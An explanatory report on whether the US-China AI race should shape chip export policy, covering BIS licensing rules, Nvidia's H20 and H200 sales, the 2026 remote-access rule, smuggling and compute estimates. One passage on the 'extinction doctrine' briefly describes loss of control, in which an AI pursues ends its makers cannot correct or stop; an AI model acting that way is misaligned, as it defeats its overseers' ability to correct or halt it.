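# Whether the outcome of the US-China AI race should shape chip export policy

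## The race, the chips and the argument that links them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American and Chinese companies are both trying to build increasingly capable AI, and many officials in Washington believe that the country whose companies stay ahead will be safer and richer. AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of them, so these officials reason that fewer chips for China means a longer American lead. Critics object that a lead is worth little, or that the race itself is the danger. Others, including the chip designer Nvidia and several people in the Trump administration, think the United States is more likely to win the race by selling China the chips.

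### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, defines such chips as fast and efficient at these calculations but slow and inefficient at others. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and the chips in Huawei's Ascend series. A developer could in principle use ordinary processors, but this would be far more expensive. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) put the cost of training a leading system of that time, such as Google DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, in the tens of millions of dollars with AI chips and orders of magnitude higher without them.

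Compute, short for computing power, depends on how many chips there are and how fast they run. Since chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind may have been using more than OpenAI. One million H100-equivalents is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

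Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a model processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular product has to answer around a billion people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) judged that inference took most of the world's AI compute. The split is more even at frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs used only a small share of research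 compute, and most of the rest went to experiments.

So a chip shortage can hold a company back in more than one way. A Chinese company might get enough chips to train one good model but too few to serve it to many customers, or to run the experiments that would lead to the next one. Even rich American companies have to choose between these uses. Anthropic schedules its training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

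Demand for AI chips keeps growing. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the past growth in training compute to using more chips, 27 percent to better chips and 33 percent to longer runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

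Data, algorithms and skilled people also matter to AI, but chips are a better target for policy because they are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues list four related properties. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Anyone can count chips and measure their speed. A handful of companies dominate the key steps of production. A trained model, by contrast, is a file, and once someone has copied it, nobody can get it back. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can therefore stop one major input at the border with an export control, a legal rule that forbids sending specified goods, software or technology abroad without a licence.

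### Four finish lines

People talk about the AI race as if everyone knew where it ended. In practice they have at least four different endings in mind.

The most dramatic possible outcome of the race is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate every rival permanently. On this view, once AI does most of the work of AI research, progress compounds and whoever is slightly ahead pulls away for good. If that is right, a lead of a few months could be worth almost any sacrifice.

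A more modest aim is to have the best models at any given time. This contest has no end, and a country's lead is the number of months by which its best models are ahead of the other's. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that the top Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" (Chan (2026), *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*), while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months. Any slippage alarms some members of Congress, including Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race even a little*.

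A country with second-best models could still gain more from AI than its rival if its factories, hospitals and offices put them to work faster. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want this more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people in all areas. Froman points out in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while US factories installed about 34,000. The comparison is at best suggestive of faster AI adoption, since industrial robots don't necessarily use AI, but it does show China's starting point in factory automation.

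Finally, winning can mean getting the rest of the world to build on a country's technology stack. The stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on, from energy and chips through cloud services and models to applications. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defining winning this way: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning."

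Much of the disagreement over chip exports comes from people having different items on this list in mind. Suppose Nvidia sells a thousand chips to a Chinese AI company. To someone who expects superintelligence soon, the sale gives a rival part of the decisive weapon. Sacks could count the same sale as a win for America, because a Chinese company that runs on Nvidia hardware is using the American stack. Both will say they want America to win the AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this change between administrations: Biden's officials came to worry about AGI, while Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that it was imminent as a distraction, after which the reason for denying China chips became much less obvious. The White House adds to the confusion by now using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, as Liu and Widder (2026) note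 in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

Some people reject the whole list. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" alongside the dominance doctrine. Its adherents agree that superintelligence may come soon, but they expect loss of control, in which the AI pursues ends that its makers cannot correct or stop. They therefore see no benefit in building it first. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, has a milder objection. Wang thinks Chinese developers would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes building power stations and getting companies to use the technology.

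### Four links

The race-based case for export controls needs four steps to link chip shipments to the security and wealth of the United States.

1. *From chips to compute.* If the United States withholds chips, Chinese developers have less compute. This fails if they find it elsewhere, by buying from Huawei, smuggling Nvidia chips, or using remote access, which means renting time on chips that sit in another country.
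2. *From compute to a lead in models.* With less compute, Chinese models stay further behind. This fails if Chinese developers make up the difference with more efficient methods, or with distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a better one.
3. *From a lead to security and economic advantage.* The country with the better models gains military, economic or political power from them. This fails if a few months are too short to do anything much with, or if the gains go to whoever uses AI best.
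4. *From advantage to export rules.* The advantage is worth what the controls cost. This fails if the controls do more harm than good, for instance by speeding up China's own chip industry, provoking retaliation or making a dangerous race more dangerous.

These are mostly questions of degree. Controls could take away half of China's compute and still set Chinese models back by only a few weeks. The argument for controls would then depend on what a few weeks are worth. Two critics of the policy may therefore have little in common. Asia Society mainly disputes the middle of the chain. It argues that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were tightening, and that there is no threshold beyond which the leader has won. However, the gap might have shrunk faster without controls. Chan accepts that controls have slowed Chinese AI and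 calls them a critical tool, but thinks they may have the drawback of speeding up China's chipmaking in the long run.

Chip export controls also have a defence that doesn't depend on the AI race. If a Chinese weapons laboratory uses American chips to design missiles, that is bad for the United States regardless of which country has the better AI. Someone who rejects the idea of an AI race can support export controls for this reason, though presumably narrower ones. Preventing such military use was also the main reason the US government gave when it first imposed the controls.

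### From choke point to policy

US officials began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The idea of intervening through chips came from a smaller group of researchers, many of whom were concerned with AI safety in general. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Tim Hwang as one of the first to explain why compute matters for governing AI. By December 2019, Khan had applied the idea to China. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the photolithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so Khan argued that the US, Dutch and Japanese governments could together stop China from making its own advanced chips.

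Khan's proposal differs from what followed in one respect, because it aimed to keep China dependent on *imports* of American and allied chips, which implies continuing to sell them. On that point it is closer to Sacks's position than to the Biden administration's.

The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech given at a technology summit on 16 September 2022, marked the break with older policy. Sullivan said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He was describing a lead in chips.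 The speech lists AI as one of several computing technologies, and names biotechnology and clean energy alongside them.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad rules on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said that China was using these goods to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One official mentioned China's 2030 ambition in AI, but nobody in the announcement mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

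The controls probably began as a military measure combined with a general wish to stay ahead in chips, and the race to superintelligence became a main justification only as the models improved. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, argues that they grew out of compute governance combined with a fashion for choke points, and that the focus on China and AGI formed in 2021 and 2022. The background of the people behind the rules partly supports this, since several had worked at CSET and one, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But Transformer, which is also critical, dates the administration's serious concern with AGI to after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the rules.

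### Who profits

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in a single quarter of 2026, then stopped shipping them despite having US approval (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Those sales were only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia took in from data centres that quarter. Its lost market share matters more. Before 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent or more of China's AI chip sales, according to Chan, and by 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent. Nvidia has called export controls misguided and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

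US model developers have the opposite interest, because they compete with Chinese developers, and a shortage of chips weakens those rivals. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models for free, and Chan told the committee that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the best-known advocates of tighter controls. OpenAI, in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, mentioned China more than 30 times to support everything from data centres to looser copyright rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read 2024 essay on the need to beat China to superintelligence and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Transformer, which describes the roles of Amodei, OpenAI and Aschenbrenner, discloses that its own main funder, formerly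 called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that appear to have shaped Biden's policy.

These interests are only a reason to check the claims. Amodei's record illustrates how little one can infer from such interests. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, that a US-China AI race could cause safety catastrophes. Amodei now wants the democracies to win that race. Owning a stake in the outcome might explain the change, but so might years of watching the models improve.

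## How the United States controls chips and rented computing power

American law requires a licence to sell China AI chips above a certain performance, rather than banning all sales outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration blocked one Nvidia chip and allowed it again three months later without changing any published threshold.

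### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can do. Chip designers count each step as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, which adjusts for the extra work of multiplying longer numbers. For example, an H200 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same at both lengths.

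Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
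| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 |

TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Inference speed often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly while generating an answer. The H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, which makes it a much better inference chip than its TPP suggests.

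BIS can review applications for chip export licences under different standards. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant has an unusually good reason. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application separately. Switching standards can open or close a market without changing the licence requirement.

### Foreign factories, blacklisted companies and chipmaking machines

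Nvidia's most advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods made in America would not cover them. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods that depend on American technology, software or machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same approach in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) to extend its controls on chipmaking equipment. A company in South Korea or Singapore may therefore need permission from the US government to ship its own product to China. The 2024 rule exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own equipment controls.

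American firms need a licence to send goods, software or technology to companies on the Entity List, and BIS will probably refuse it. The list must be kept up to date to stay effective, but the administration has been reluctant to add to it. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, the Commerce Department held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the department had added no Chinese company since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

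Separate rules cover the machines that make chips. They take longer to have an effect than a chip ban because they limit what Chinese factories can produce years later, but they matter more if the aim is to keep China from supplying itself with chips. One can consistently favour selling China chips while refusing it the machines, which is close to what Khan proposed in 2019.

### Nvidia designs around the thresholds

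Officials justified the October 2022 rule mainly by China's military use of chips. The rule applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which were otherwise close to its best products.

BIS dropped the connection test a year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main threshold became a TPP of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance per unit of area. Officials said they wanted to close loopholes in the first rule. The bureau issued the chip rule alongside a rule on chipmaking equipment and additions to the Entity List (National Law Review, 2023).

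Nvidia responded with the H20, which was almost certainly designed to stay below the new thresholds. One threshold was a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 has 2,368. Another applied to smaller chips with a TPP of at least 3.2 per square millimetre, and the H20 has about 2.9. This was legal, and arguably a predictable response to a published threshold.

The Biden administration's last attempt was much broader. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers with different licensing terms, so that trusted countries could get chips easily and most others could get only limited numbers. It also put the first export control on model weights, covering certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The bureau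 said it wanted to protect national security while easing exports to destinations that posed no security concern.

Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, later told Congress that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem and was not "worth replacing".

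### The H20: blocked, allowed, unwanted

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars because it had built up stock and orders for the chip and could not sell as many anywhere else.

In July the administration reversed its block on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was far from America's best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials also linked the decision to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

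By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The episode is awkward for both camps in Washington. The administration traded away the H20, which one camp had wanted to deny China. The other camp wanted to keep China dependent on the chip, but Lutnick had explained that plan on television, and Beijing noticed it.

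### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff. The word probably matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge an import duty on chips from Taiwan that stop in the United States on their way to China.

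BIS turned the announcement into a regulation in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on these main conditions:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X only just fits, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are well outside.
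- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau are at most half of the number shipped to users in the United States.
- The sale doesn't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

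The volume cap may be looser than it sounds, because it seems to count every unit of the chip that American customers have ever received, and they bought many H200s before Blackwell replaced it. The condition on factory capacity could matter more, since AI chips are scarce and almost any production for China uses capacity that could serve another customer. Much depends on how sceptically BIS reads the exporter's certificate.

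Kessler justified the change in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule presents the change as necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. In 2022, Sullivan had cited American leadership as a reason to withhold chips. The goal had hardly changed by 2026, but the government now argued that controlled sales would advance it.

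### How many H200s China has received

Very few H200s reached China at first. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports to mainland China and Hong Kong had been "minimal" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

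The best public figure for H200s in mainland China comes from an August Financial Times report, which Reuters summarised in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). According to the report, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 chips that Washington had cleared each company to buy, and other companies expected similar batches. If the newspaper's two sources were right, the mainland had at least 20,000 H200s by late summer, equivalent to about 1 percent of the compute that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

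More chips may be in Hong Kong. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) puts the stock there at about 600,000, but it gives no source, and the figure fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $35,000, that would pay for roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost at least $15 billion. A total in the tens of thousands is much more plausible.

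According to the Financial Times report, Beijing held back purchases because officials wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, leaving Chinese chipmakers a protected market at home. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China now issues its own import licences for H200s case by case. A shipment therefore needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments, which have different aims.

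Sending the chips to Hong Kong suits both governments. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the easier January rule covers sales there. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial. Hong Kong is also outside the mainland's customs border, and Chinese regulators have told companies they can send the chips there.

Nvidia's outlook for the current quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. This is weak evidence about what will happen, because Nvidia also forecast no such revenue in August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*) and then made the $2.4 billion of sales. It has since stopped shipping the chips.

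### Renting the chips instead

While officials argued over which chips Chinese companies could buy, those companies could legally rent much better ones abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export law. The advice made sense when cloud computing mostly meant websites and office software. By 2025, it allowed a Chinese developer to train a model in Malaysia on Blackwell chips that the developer could never have imported.

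It was also unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy such chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on this possible loophole. At the July hearing the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga criticized the guidance for suggesting that Chinese companies could keep any Blackwells they had already obtained. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report their own violation. Huizenga wanted him to say plainly that they had to give up the chips, but Kessler did not.

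BIS finally acted on rented computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies immediately, but the public can still comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing controls through data centres in third countries. The text of the rule, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives a more specific aim, which is to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's term for AI).

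The rule regulates the supply of chips to companies that rent out computing power, not the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The requirement also applies if a data centre switches to such customers after receiving the chips.

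"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is 757 H200s. For B200s, it is about 330.

A single data centre's unlicensed allowance, equivalent to 757 H200s, is very little by the standards of frontier AI. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 757 H200s more than two years at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a typical rate for large training runs. So no one will train a competitive model on one data centre's allowance.

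A developer could still rent 700 chips in each of many places, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres (those networked to work as one) but apparently not in separate ones. Scattered chips lack the fast connections that a large training run needs, but they can answer customers' questions and run small experiments, which take up most of a developer's compute. The rule therefore probably restricts large training runs more than Chinese AI services, which fits its stated aim.

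The second half of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud provider can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

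Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't easily take back chips already running in Johor, but it can refuse to supply the next generation. That is a serious threat to a company whose business is renting out the newest hardware. After two weeks, it is impossible to know how many data centres will comply.

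The January and November rules are an odd combination. A Chinese company can get permission to own 100,000 H200s in Shenzhen, while a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to receive the chips if it plans to rent a thousand of them to that company. The difference may exist because buyers in China accept conditions and pay the 25 percent, and because data centres abroad often have Blackwells, which the administration won't sell to China at all. But American officials have the least hope of checking how chips are used when they are in a Chinese data centre. If the aim is to prevent the training of advanced models, it would have been more natural to restrict sales to China more tightly than rentals abroad.

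### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The rule came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of also passing Nvidia chips on to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. According to a headline in The Information, ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, led to more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. These figures may measure different things, and neither establishes how many chips crossed the border illegally.

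ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the official timeline of the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected its sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly said that Commerce had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

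This dispute may explain why, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive that month after admitting an affair with Alice Huang. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, and on 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, although in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and disputed that Alice Huang was a Chinese agent. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing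 by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

His concession matters for policy whatever the investigators find, because Nvidia had opposed tracking requirements partly by arguing that there was no smuggling problem, and it can no longer make that argument.

### Four bills in Congress

Many members of Congress think the administration has too much freedom to relax the controls and too little ability to enforce them. Four bills try to change this:

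- **The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export law to remote access itself. BIS could then regulate renting directly, without having to go through the supply of chips, and a later administration could not undo this by withdrawing a rule.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would let Congress review licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China, much as it reviews large arms sales. It is largely a response to the H200 decision.
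- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department track exported chips, so that it notices when they leave the country they were meant for.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

None of the four bills was law by mid-November 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, and ABC News described proposals like the other three as still before the Senate. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then has to start again. The November rule may have reduced the pressure to pass the remote access bill.

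Supporters of the Chip Security Act rarely mention that tracking chips could make China trust them less. Chinese regulators have already cited the proposal for tracking as a reason to distrust the H20. That distrust hardly matters if the goal is to keep chips out of China, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to keep Chinese developers on American hardware.

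## Whether withholding chips widens the lead

Chinese AI developers have far less compute than American ones, and their best models are probably between six months and a year behind. Supporters of export controls attribute this delay to the compute shortage. They are probably partly right, but Chinese developers also have less money, and they have found several ways to make up for missing chips. Controls may also help China's chipmakers in the long run, which would narrow the American lead later even if controls widen it now.

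### Counting chips and measuring computing power

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3:1 to about 100:1. Most of the disagreement comes from analysts counting different things.

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The projection uses delivery data from the research firm SemiAnalysis. China's total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. Harithas left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

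A simple count treats all chips as equal, but many of China's are weak. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's TPP, so 1.9 million H20s are equivalent to about 285,000 H100s. Some of those H20s probably never arrived, because both governments obstructed sales in 2025. Harithas acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger than the gap in chip numbers.

Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official who wants tighter controls, cited a much more lopsided estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The institute estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Measured in Nvidia B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 and the United States 6.89 million. The American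 figure presumably includes chips that American companies design and have made in Taiwan.

The two estimates are compatible because one covers the existing stock of chips and the other covers a single year's production. More than half of China's chips in the CSIS count came from Nvidia. If China could no longer import chips and could add only Huawei's output, its share of the world's compute would shrink every year.

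According to Feith, the Council on Foreign Relations found that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei could compensate by making more chips, but the Institute for Progress's figures suggest that it can't make nearly enough.

Comparing companies is more useful than comparing countries for predicting who will have the best model. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites an estimate that OpenAI now has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

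### Smuggled and rented chips

According to Feith, Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute.

This implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, not much more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the time. The public argument over H200 sales also seems somewhat misplaced, since the roughly 20,000 H200s that had reached mainland China by late summer 2026 were only about 3 percent of the median estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output may also be smaller than the smuggled supply. The top of the Institute for Progress's range for that output is 640,000 H100-equivalents, even if one B300 counts as four H100s.

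The range is wide because smugglers conceal their trade, but individual cases show that it can be large. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

There seems to be no good public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS gave no figure when it announced its November rule on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best evidence is the delays that companies expect without that compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Beijing developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas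 compute. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and could slip into 2027. Anonymous sources provided both companies' timelines, and they may want to make the rule look harsh or to excuse a late product.

Rental prices offer a weaker hint. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The fall could have many causes, but one would expect it if Chinese customers had been renting a noticeable share of these chips.

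### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually measure the lag by asking how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, got almost the same score on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April, so it was nearly seven months behind o4-mini. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) use a similar approach. Clark (2026) reports UK AISI's results in *Import AI 465*.

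| Evaluator | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
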